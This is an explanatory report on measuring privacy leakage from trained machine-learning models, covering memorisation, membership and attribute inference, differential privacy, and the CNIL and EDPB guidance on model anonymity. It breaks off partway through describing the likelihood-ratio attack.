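# How practitioners assess privacy leakage from machine-learning models

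## What a trained model can reveal about its training data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts these until the program does well on a collection of examples, the training data. The examples often describe people, such as hospital records, card payments, photographs and private messages. The owner may then put the model behind a website, build it into an app or publish its parameters. The training data isn't released with the model, but the model still contains some of the information in it. Privacy leakage is information about the people in the training data that someone can learn from a model or its outputs. Over the past decade, researchers, companies and regulators have developed ways to measure it.

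Leakage, in this sense, is what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else from the same population. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, drew this distinction by separating inferences about a population from inferences about the people in the training data. Suppose that training uncovers a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone can then infer something about the genome of a stranger with the trait, whether or not the stranger's data went into the model. This inference is not leakage, and no developer can prevent it and still have a useful model, because the model is meant to learn such correlations.

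### Why training leaves traces of single records

Training aims for generalisation, which is good performance on cases outside the training data. Memorisation is a model's retention of details of particular training records, beyond the general patterns. An annex to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call in which the French data-protection regulator and its partners sought testers for audit software, illustrates the consequence with a medical classifier that returns probabilities, such as 99.8% ill and 0.2% healthy. If someone submits Mr X's file and the score comes back abnormally close to 100%, that suggests his file was in the training data. It does not prove it, because a textbook case of the disease would score high anyway. The score therefore has to be compared with the one he would have received from a model trained without his file.

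Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built a definition on that comparison. Train the model many times with a given record and many times without it, and compare how often the finished model gets the record's label right:

mem = Pr[correct label, record included] − Pr[correct label, record left out]

A classifier might correctly diagnose a patient with ordinary symptoms in 99 of 100 trainings that include her record and in 97 of 100 that omit it. Her value is the difference between the two rates, 0.02. For a second patient, with an unusual form of the disease, the counts might be 98 and 20, which gives a value of 0.78. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The second patient's record has left a trace in the model, because the model's diagnosis of her depends on whether her record was in the training data.

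Memorisation often shows up as overfitting, where the model performs better on its training examples than on new examples from the same population. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that labelled about 97% of their training images correctly and about 85% of new ones. Feldman's memorisation value, averaged over the training data, equals this gap in expectation. A gap of 12 points on about 25,000 training images is therefore equivalent to about 3,000 fully memorised labels.

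The gap between a model's training and test performance is easy to measure, and a large gap is a sign of privacy risk, but a small one does not show that a model is safe. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that the gap is an average, so it cannot identify the memorised records, and that memorisation usually begins before overfitting. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) adds the case of a malicious training algorithm that colludes with the attacker by building into the model a signal of which records were used in training.

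Better training would not remove the problem, because memorising rare records can improve accuracy. Feldman argues that most real data has a long tail of small subgroups, so a training set of n records will contain many subgroups with a single example. Some of these are outliers that will hardly ever recur. Others have a frequency of around 1/n, so they will turn up again, and remembering the one example helps with the next. The training procedure cannot distinguish the two kinds from one example, so memorising both gives better accuracy. In a numerical example with 50,000 possible items, 50,000 samples and a standard long-tailed distribution, about 17% of samples appear once. Failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points to an achievable error rate of about 15%. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, extended the argument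 by showing that, in a linear setting, a model that has memorised rare features separately can also handle test cases that combine them.

In theory, a model benefits from memorising the record of a patient with an unusual disease, who also has the most to lose if that record leaks. The medical evidence is consistent with this. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a paper on chest X-ray models, describes an earlier large audit of medical imaging models in which privacy risk was concentrated in a tail of patients and rose with model capacity. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that small hospital cohorts increase the risk because they often lead to heavy memorisation.

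In language models, repetition matters as well as rarity. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation grows faster than linearly with the number of copies of a text, and that models trained on data containing duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. Timing also matters. *Hubble* (2025) presents a set of language models built for such experiments, with passages planted at different stages of training. The final model did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while passages that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout.

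Text with no duplicates in the training data can still leak. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) traced copied passages of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from the output of a model called Comma back to its training data. When Comma generated text without a prompt, half of the longest copied passages appeared in full only once in that data, although their first 50 tokens had a median of 25 occurrences. A model can evidently start with an opening that is repeated often and go on to copy text that appears only once.

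### What an attacker can try to learn

Testers measure leakage by playing the attacker, and the literature sorts attacks by what the attacker wants.

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker usually has the record already, so the harm comes from what being in that dataset reveals about the person. *SoK*, a survey of inference attacks by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease, where membership reveals that the patient had the infection. CNIL's examples are a register of psychiatric patients and the database of a dating app. Shokri and colleagues showed that the concern applied to realistic data by guessing membership with over 70%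 accuracy in attacks on models trained on Texas hospital discharge records.

A successful attack is more worrying the less the attacker had to know beforehand. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk, especially where the training data carries no direct identifiers. An attacker who needs most of a patient's file to succeed, for example, may learn only where the patient received care. A model fails the paper's proposed test if the details that reveal membership also single out one individual, as a unique diagnosis would.

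Attribute inference means using a model to deduce an unknown property of a person from other facts about them. In CNIL's example, the attacker knows a person's age, sex and postcode and wants to find their income. The attacker submits the profile with different incomes and compares the model's confidence in each case. Confidence is moderate at €20,000 and very high at €80,000, so the attacker infers €80,000. This is a clear harm, since the person may never have told anyone their income. Leakage is hard to measure, however, because anyone can guess that people in a rich district earn a lot. A tester has to subtract what the attacker could have guessed without the model. Salem and colleagues give the extreme case of an attribute with only one possible value, where every attacker is right but their success is no evidence of leakage.

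Reconstruction means computing an approximation of a training record from a model's parameters or outputs. CNIL describes an attack on a face-recognition model that starts from an image of random grey pixels, to which the model assigns a 0.01% probability of showing Mr Dupont. The attacker works out which pixels to lighten or darken to raise that probability, changes them slightly, gets 0.05%, and repeats until a blurred but identifiable face appears. The US standards agency NIST (2025) is more cautious about this technique, known as model inversion, and says it produces images that resemble a class of training images but cannot directly recover the images themselves. In face recognition, however, each class is one person, so a resembling image can still reveal what that person looks like. NIST also lists stronger attacks. One recovers a training record when the attacker already has every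 other record, and another reconstructs training data from the parameters of certain classifiers.

Extraction means getting a generative model, one that produces text or images, to output pieces of its training data. It can expose names, addresses or diagnoses to people who knew nothing about the victim. Much of the training data that these models repeat is harmless, so *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) separates output that reveals something about a patient from the stock phrases that hospital notes share.

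Property inference targets facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of women in a hospital's dataset. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) demonstrated it on language models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained a second time on specialised data. The victim is usually the organisation, which may have business reasons to keep such figures confidential. Salem and colleagues also note a benign use, in which an auditor checks whether a training set under-represents some group.

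Most assessments concentrate on membership inference. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) calls it the primary tool for measuring leakage and says that it bounds the success of other attacks. But when Salem and colleagues worked out which kinds of security imply which others, they found that resistance to membership inference does not in general guarantee resistance to reconstruction, because the two attackers may have different capabilities.

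### Threat models and the vocabulary of testing

A test result means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can access, knows already and wants to learn.

Attackers can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the model's outputs. A service that returns full probabilities reveals more than one that returns only a label, and the owner can limit the number of queries. White-box access includes the parameters, and owners grant it when they publish a model or install it on customers' phones. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data, so two reports may use the term for different tests.

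An attacker's background knowledge can range from general statistics about the population to every training record but one. The computing budget covers the queries the attacker can send and the models they can train. The goal includes the kind of attack and the kind of victim. Salem and colleagues explain that testing on randomly drawn records measures the risk to an average person, while the risk to outliers can be much higher, so a tester who cares about the worst case must deliberately choose the most exposed records.

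A usable threat model for the disease classifier might describe an outsider who wants to know whether a particular patient is in the register. This outsider has a web account and can submit 1,000 records a day and see the probabilities. They also have the patient's complete file and some similar public records, and can train a few dozen models.

Two rates describe how well such an attacker does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. If an attack flags 60 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members, its TPR is 6% and its FPR is 0.1%. It misses most members, but nearly all those it flags are members, which is why assessors look at the TPR when the FPR is low.

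Testers also need examples of how a model's outputs differ between members (records in its training data) and non-members. They get these examples by training a shadow model, which imitates the target, on data they choose, so they know which records are members. Shokri and colleagues invented the technique to attack commercial services whose workings they could not see.

A canary is an artificial record planted in the training data so that testers can measure how much the model leaks it. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) planted artificial DNA sequences at controlled repetition rates, then tried to detect and extract them after training. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr used deliberately mislabelled images in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) to show that well-chosen canaries also stand in for the most vulnerable real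 records.

### Differential privacy

Attacks measure leakage after the fact. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set in advance, on how much one unit of data can change the distribution of a training procedure's results. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

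Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. When both are zero, the record makes no difference, but the model is useless because nothing in the data can affect it.

Differential privacy limits how well membership inference can work. Let S be the set of trained models for which an attacker would answer "member". The probability that training produces a model in S is the attacker's TPR if the record was included and the FPR if it was not, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and an FPR of 0.1%, no attacker can exceed a TPR of about 0.27%. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the bound allows a TPR of 100% at the same FPR.

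Differential privacy is often used with large values of ε, which give weak guarantees. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), analysts usually choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics but accept values up to 10 for deep learning. NIST reports that the 2020 US census release used 19.61. Ponomareva and colleagues argue that even a weak guarantee is better than none. Aerni and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that training with too little noise for a meaningful guarantee protected against their attacks better than five defences with no guarantee.

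A procedure that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy. If δ were one over the number of records, it would expose one person on average. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) therefore prefer a smaller δ in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Ponomareva and colleagues note that common methods do not fail this drastically.

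A guarantee also has a privacy unit, the thing it protects: one record, one text sequence or all of one person's data. If the unit is a record and a patient has eight records, then at δ = 0 the limit for the patient as a whole is 8ε, which may be too weak to protect the patient meaningfully.

The standard way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, introduced by Abadi and colleagues. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a random group of examples, computes a gradient for each (the change in the parameters that would reduce the error on that example), averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters. DP-SGD makes two changes. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, which limits any one record's influence, and it adds random noise in proportion to C, which hides the influence that remains. A procedure called the privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all steps.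 The accounting method can greatly affect the ε that can be proved for the same training. For one run of 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gave an ε of about 1.26, while an older theorem gave 9.34.

The noise added in differentially private training reduces accuracy. Feldman cites a 2017 comparison in which private training reached 98% instead of 99.2% on one image benchmark and 82.7% instead of 92.8% on another, and his theory predicts that accuracy falls more for rare subgroups. But Ponomareva and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation, a private model can come close to the accuracy of an ordinary one. Differential privacy also does not address whether people consented to the use of their data, and NIST cites negative results for it as a defence against property inference.

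### Upper limits, lower limits and judgements

An assessment can produce a proved upper limit on leakage, a measured lower limit, or a documented judgement, and readers who mistake one for another will misunderstand the result.

Differential privacy gives an upper limit on privacy leakage. The limit holds against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented, provided the developer trained the model as the proof assumes. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that academic papers often get this wrong, for example by calculating the limit without counting the trial runs used to choose training settings.

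An attack gives a lower limit on how much a model leaks. Rearranging the inequality above gives ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR). The hypothetical attack with a TPR of 6% and an FPR of 0.1% therefore suggests an ε of at least about 4, although this estimate is uncertain because the FPR is based on a single false alarm. Such a result would cast doubt on a developer's claim that ε = 1. A failed attack proves very little, because a better one may succeed. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* acknowledges that its own shadow-model test may understate the true risk.

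Neither number alone determines whether a release is acceptable. Practitioners also have to judge who might attack, how sensitive the data is and how much remaining risk is tolerable. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the choice between formal protection, informal defences and testing as a business or policy decision, and add that sometimes none of them is enough.

Proved limits, measurements and written judgements are needed at different times. An organisation that intends to publish a model's parameters has the strongest need for a proved limit, because it cannot control who attacks them or for how long. It must decide before training, because DP-SGD changes the training itself. Buyers also need to examine such proofs. NIST wrote its guidelines on differential privacy partly for customers whose software vendor promises that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the database. Measurement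 comes after training and before release, and must be repeated after every retraining. NIST recommends it even for models trained with differential privacy, as a complement to the theory. Whoever is legally responsible for the model is responsible for the written judgement. In the European Union, that includes a developer who wants to treat a model as anonymous and therefore outside data-protection law. According to CNIL, that claim very often requires a documented analysis showing that the model resists extraction tests.

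## The French regulator's method for deciding whether a model is anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. The GDPR still governs the training of a model on personal data, but if the finished model is anonymous, the developer can use and share it without the duties that apply to personal data, such as informing people and letting them exercise their rights. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) is a how-to sheet for developers who need to find out whether their model is anonymous. It is the English version of guidance that CNIL (2025) released in July 2025.

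### The legal question

The sheet builds on an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it does not always, because information about people can remain in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities therefore have to assess each case individually.

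Some models can never qualify, because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. An example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person in order to mimic their voice. Any other model is anonymous if two things are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
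- the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The first condition includes "probabilistic" extraction, so an inference can count even if the attacker isn't certain that it is right.

Both likelihoods depend on the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, so the analysis excludes far-fetched attacks. The EDPB wants authorities to judge this on objective factors, including the training data and procedure, the setting in which the model is released, the extra information an attacker would need, the cost of getting it, and current and future technology. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people can attack it in unknown ways. But the developer of an internal model still has to consider outsiders who might get hold of it.

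Developers have to prove their claim. The EDPB lists the evidence that authorities should ideally find in the developer's files, including the threat model, the precautions taken with each data source, the ratio of training data to parameters, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the evidence does not show that the developer took effective measures, the authority can conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model.

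### When a model needs attack tests

CNIL expects a documented analysis of every model trained on personal data. In most cases the analysis must include attack tests, and CNIL offers nine indicators to help developers decide whether the tests are needed.

Three of the indicators concern the training data. The first is the presence of names, faces, voices, addresses or exact dates of birth, which make people easy to identify. The other two are rare records and duplicated records, both familiar causes of memorisation.

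Four of the signs that a model may not be anonymous concern the model and its training: a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting, the lack of a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, and the use of personal data in fine-tuning. The last two are that the model generates content resembling its training data, and that researchers or journalists have reported successful attacks on similar models in a comparable context.

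The list is most useful before training, because many of the indicators come with a remedy. A developer can delete or generalise identifying details, remove exact and approximate duplicates, choose a smaller model, or train with differential privacy. CNIL also suggests removing rare records or merging them into aggregates, but does not discuss the drawbacks. If Feldman is right that remembering rare examples improves accuracy, a hospital that drops its most unusual patients from the training data will get a model that works less well for such patients.

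A single indicator can be enough to make a test necessary, but a test may still be needed when all nine are absent. Similarly, if a quick trial with a few specific prompts makes a language model repeat some of its training data, the developer knows that the model has memorised something, but learns very little from a trial that finds nothing.

CNIL illustrates the indicators with three examples. In the first, an organisation trains a large language model on enormous collections of unaltered internet text, so the data has not been anonymised. Some of the text probably contains personal data because it comes from so many sources, and the model's function is to generate text.

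The second example is a model that predicts a population's risk of lung cancer from air pollution, trained on patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Few patients come from certain parts of the region, so the records of those who do are outliers. An attacker could use the model's scores to find out whether one of these patients has lung cancer. For CNIL, this indicator is enough on its own.

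In the third example, a neural network is trained to recognise household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few of the training households own an appliance, the network may make much more confident predictions for those households than for other households that own it, which would reveal who took part in the data collection. Here CNIL cites both the rare data and the large number of parameters.

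In all three examples, CNIL concludes that the developer must test the model. A developer who wants to skip testing could offer a theoretical argument, for instance that the model is too small to store much of its training data, but the sheet contains no example of a model that doesn't need testing.

### Running the tests

The developer first works out which attacks are realistic and then tries them. CNIL names five kinds: regurgitation tests (extraction attempts on a generative model), membership inference, "exfiltration" (which CNIL does not define here), model inversion and reconstruction. It also suggests measuring how much the model's architecture can memorise. CNIL's list omits attribute inference, which the EDPB's includes. Both lists are only indicative, and a developer whose model works with sensitive traits would be wise to test for attribute inference too.

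CNIL and the EDPB both warn that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

Some attacks require a lot of expertise and computing power, so CNIL recommends starting with the easy ones. If an attack succeeds, the developer identifies the type of personal data it extracted. The developer can then either stop testing and assume that an attacker could extract every type of data in the training set just as easily, or try all the remaining realistic attacks and estimate a separate likelihood for each type of data.

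CNIL gives the example of a hospital that wants a language model to help write consultation reports. The hospital trains the model on public text, then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports, in which codes or similar substitutes replace direct identifiers. It finds that simple queries can extract personal data from the public text. If the hospital stops testing there, it has to assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, and it has to protect the model accordingly. If it tests further, it may find that the reports are much harder to extract, in which case CNIL would expect different safeguards.

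Further testing cannot show that the hospital's model is anonymous, because easy methods have already extracted personal data from it. It can only change what the hospital has to do as a result. It also takes more work, and a finding that the reports are hard to extract would be only as reliable as the attacks used to test it.

### What to keep on file

CNIL wants the developer's file to cover both prevention and testing. The main contents are:

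- any data protection impact assessment (the GDPR's procedure for analysing high-risk uses of data), or the reasons for not doing one
- the advice of the organisation's data protection officer
- the measures taken to limit leakage, broken down by data source, with attack scenarios ranging from the weakest attacker to the strongest
- theoretical arguments that the model resists attack
- the results of attack tests
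- any description of the remaining risks for the people who will deploy the model.

The developer must be able to show the file to CNIL. Sharing the analysis with users of the model is good practice but not compulsory.

A conclusion that a model is anonymous can become outdated as attacks improve. CNIL's companion checklist, *Development of AI Systems* (2026), tells developers to set up a process for regular reassessment. If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer has to prevent further exploitation of the weakness and consider whether anyone has already used it. If a resulting data breach puts people at risk, the developer must report it to CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, must also inform the people affected. CNIL may order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. However, a developer who did a thorough analysis, could not have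 foreseen the new attack and responded properly may not be liable, so the file can also serve as a defence.

### A model and the system around it

The EDPB's opinion is about models, but CNIL also considers AI systems, which consist of a model and the software around it, such as a user interface. CNIL accepts that protections in this software can sometimes make the likelihood of re-identifying people through the system insignificant, even if the model itself is not anonymous. Using the system may then fall outside the GDPR.

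For this to work, even malicious users must be unable to access or copy the model itself. The provider can also restrict who has access, modify the outputs, encrypt the model, log its use and require strong authentication. A system must always undergo attack tests, whereas a model may occasionally be exempt. The tests on a system include attempts to access the model through it. The provider's theoretical analysis may also need to consider known ways around output filters.

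Suppose the hospital lets its doctors use the report-writing model only through an internal tool that limits the number of queries and removes names from the answers. If realistic attacks on the tool fail, the doctors' use of it might fall outside the GDPR. In its decision diagram, CNIL (2025) allows the hospital to presume this only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for each type of personal data. The model inside the tool remains subject to the GDPR, so the hospital still has duties as its owner.

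Filters cannot make the model itself anonymous. Both regulators require the analysis of a model to consider people with direct access to it, who can bypass a filter in the surrounding software. A developer who publishes a model's parameters therefore cannot rely on filters. Users also cannot easily tell from the outside whether a system's protections work, so CNIL recommends that the provider share enough documentation for them to check.

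### No numerical pass mark

The EDPB opinion's anonymity criteria and CNIL's testing instructions set no numerical pass mark, required metric or minimum sample size. The EDPB asks for "metrics on the likelihood of re-identification" but does not name any. CNIL tells developers to check for overfitting with "a relevant metric" and says that the acceptable number of parameters depends on the context. If a membership inference attack has a TPR of 6% at an FPR of 0.1%, the developer cannot determine from either text whether the model passes.

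The lack of a sample size matters because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patient records, tries to extract 1,000 of them chosen at random, and fails every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 0.3% of the records, or 300 patients, could still be extractable. Testing more records would lower this figure, but no random sample short of the whole dataset can bring it to zero. The hospital would do better to test its most exposed records and explain in its file how it chose them.

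Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The EDPB wants authorities to decide case by case, and a fixed number could soon be out of date. Better tools may still make different developers' results easier to compare. In a project called PANAME, CNIL is working with partners on audit software to assess whether a model processes personal data.

The closest thing to a legal threshold comes from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) summarise. A means of identifying someone does not count if its likelihood of success is insignificant in reality, because the attempt would be impossible or illegal, or would take disproportionate time, money and labour. Illegality rules out a means only if the law is an effective deterrent. For example, if there is strong evidence that criminals are likely to steal and misuse a dataset, its owner has to take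 that risk into account.

### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The EDPB adopted the draft guidelines for consultation on 7 July 2026. They cover anonymisation in general, including AI models. Their main change is to make anonymity depend on who holds the data. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The EDPB took this approach from a Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB*.

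Two of the EDPB's examples show the difference. In the first, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. In the second, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, and the institute decides for itself what to do with them, so the test is whether the institute can identify the patients.

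By the same reasoning, a hospital's disease classifier could be anonymous for an independent institute that receives it, even if the hospital has to treat it as personal data. This could make it easier to share models with a few well-chosen partners, but the draft also limits the benefit:

- If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient as well.
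- If anyone can download the data, the developer has to consider everyone who might do so.
- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical protections.
- Developers should be wary of arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, because motives are hard to prove and can change.

The law firm Slaughter and May concludes that the draft requires more evidence from organisations that rely on a legal prohibition or a recipient's lack of interest. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the resources needed for re-identification, which would widen the range of attacks that count as realistic.

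Assessing each holder separately can be complicated, and an organisation that overlooks one holder's abilities may wrongly declare its data anonymous. The EDPB therefore offers a simplified approach, in which the organisation ignores the differences between holders and asks whether anyone could identify people in the data. This approach may lead the organisation to treat anonymous data as personal, but it can then assess holders individually to refine the result.

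Under the draft, data counts as anonymous if it meets three criteria: it contains no combination of attributes unique to one person, no one can link it to other data about the same person, and no one can draw certain inferences from it. Data that fails any criterion needs further analysis. The third criterion, No Inference, is the most relevant to models because they do not usually contain records that someone could isolate or link.

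An inference violates this criterion if it concerns a specific person, could affect their rights and relies on the data rather than on general knowledge. Inferences about a population do not violate it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from past loans which kinds of people often fail to repay and applies this to a new applicant. By contrast, someone who can tell from a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club that Alex's data went into it has learned that Alex is a member.

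When the reasoning behind an inference is hard to trace, the draft offers a way to tell whether the inference relies on a person's records. The organisation produces the anonymised data twice, once with those records and once without. If the inference is possible only with the records included, it relies on them. For a model, differential privacy and Feldman's definition of memorisation are based on the same comparison. The draft thus gives developers a legal reason to use tests based on shadow models.

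The EDPB also counts an attack as successful if it works against just one person in a large dataset, but the attacker must have good reason to believe the result. For example, using a company's data to infer all its employees' salaries does not violate the No Inference criterion if the attacker gets only one right and cannot tell which. The TPR at a low FPR is therefore a better guide than an attack's average accuracy here too. The draft does not say how confident the attacker has to be.

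The EDPB's consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. The final version is due to replace guidance from 2014. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB told authorities to use that guidance in their assessments, but they are supposed to follow the most recent guidance, so the final text will affect how they assess models. Until it is published, developers can use the draft to gauge the EDPB's views, but its details may change.

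The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws meant to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Their next step was to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. If the final law keeps that definition, the legal question about models will stay the same.

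### Is the risk overstated?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, objects that EU rules treat releasing a trained model as about as risky as releasing its training data. Someone who has only the model must attack it to learn anything about that data, and Domingo-Ferrer argues that such attacks are less effective in the real world than the literature suggests. If so, developers who use differential privacy may be sacrificing accuracy for protection they don't need.

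The paper illustrates the limits of membership inference with an attacker, Alice, who knows a few facts about her neighbour Neil and discovers that a record matching them was in the training data. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same characteristics, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in it. She might still learn his income, but only if all the matching records show similar incomes. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review he co-wrote of many membership inference attacks. None of them was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model that did not overfit.

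Reconstruction is also difficult for other reasons. An attacker could guess possible records and use membership inference to check each one, but if a record contains 64 bits of information, this is as hard as guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key. Other methods require the gradients from training, which an attacker with only the finished model does not have. Without the original data, the attacker may also be unable to tell a real record from a plausible invented one.

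The law does not require the attacker to be certain. The EDPB's opinion covers probabilistic extraction, and under the draft guidelines an inference counts if the attacker is confident enough to treat the person differently. For example, an employer who thinks a job applicant is probably in a register of psychiatric patients may reject the applicant without proof. The opinion also requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every person, so showing that attacks usually fail is not enough.

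Neil's deniability also depends on Alice knowing little about him. If she had his complete medical file, probably nobody else's record would match it. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that membership reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the training data has the same disease, which is the case in a disease register.

The comparison with a cryptographic key assumes that the attacker has to guess the whole record, but a generative model may output it. For example, the language model Comma copied long passages from its training data without any prompt. Domingo-Ferrer regards prompting as another form of guessing, but accepts that membership inference works far better on language models' fine-tuning data than on their original training data. In CNIL's hospital example, the model is fine-tuned on medical reports.

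Domingo-Ferrer is right that publishing a model usually reveals much less than publishing its training data, and many of the people in the data may face little risk. CNIL's method is consistent with both points, since CNIL asks developers to find out how much a model leaks and treats differential privacy as one of several possible remedies. The objection is a good argument against requiring differential privacy for every model, but it gives little reason to drop the tests.

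## Measuring membership inference where false alarms are rare

If a developer tests a model for membership inference and scores the attack by the share of its guesses that are right, a damaging attack can look harmless.

Suppose an attack flags 500 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members. Its TPR is 5% and its FPR is 0.1%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on members and on non-members, is (5% + 99.9%) / 2, or about 52%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Yet 500 of the 510 people it flagged, or 98%, are members. If the training data is a register of psychiatric patients, the attacker has correctly identified 500 patients and can be almost certain about each person flagged.

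### Why average scores mislead

In the years after Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, many researchers reported an attack's balanced accuracy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using two imaginary attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first is a threat. Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to missed members and false alarms. An attacker who wants to expose patients can miss most of them and still expose some, but each false alarm makes the remaining accusations less believable.

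Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 92% of new pictures correctly. They then tried the simplest known attack, which flags the pictures with the lowest loss (the error that training reduces). Its balanced accuracy was 60%, but its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members of the training set, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack could identify non-members, which rarely harms anyone, but it could not identify members with any confidence.

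Another common score is the AUC, or area under the curve. An attack usually gives each record a number, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a record counts as a member. A higher threshold lowers both the TPR and the FPR. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. With the AUC, the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the score averages over all of them, including those with an FPR above 50%, which are useless to an attacker. The imaginary attack that exposes 0.1% of users perfectly has an AUC only just above 50%.

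Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full curve on a logarithmic scale so that the low rates are visible. This has since become the standard measure, and it changed the ranking of existing attacks. At an FPR of 0.1%, Shokri and colleagues' original method found 0.3% of the members of the CIFAR-10 training set, although its balanced accuracy was nearly 60%. A method with a balanced accuracy of only 53.5% found 2.2%, because it made confident predictions only about outliers.

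### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues also built a new attack for low FPRs, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA. It automates the with-and-without comparison from CNIL's example of Mr X. To test whether his file was in the training data, the tester takes five steps:

1. Train shadow models on random selections of similar data, so that half of the models have seen Mr X's file and half have not. The same models can serve for every other record, because each record is in a random half of the selections.
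2. Ask each shadow model about Mr X, note the probability p that it gives to his correct diagnosis, and convert it to log(p/(1−p)). Raw probabilities bunch up just below 1. The scaled values spread out in roughly the bell shape of a Gaussian (normal) distribution.
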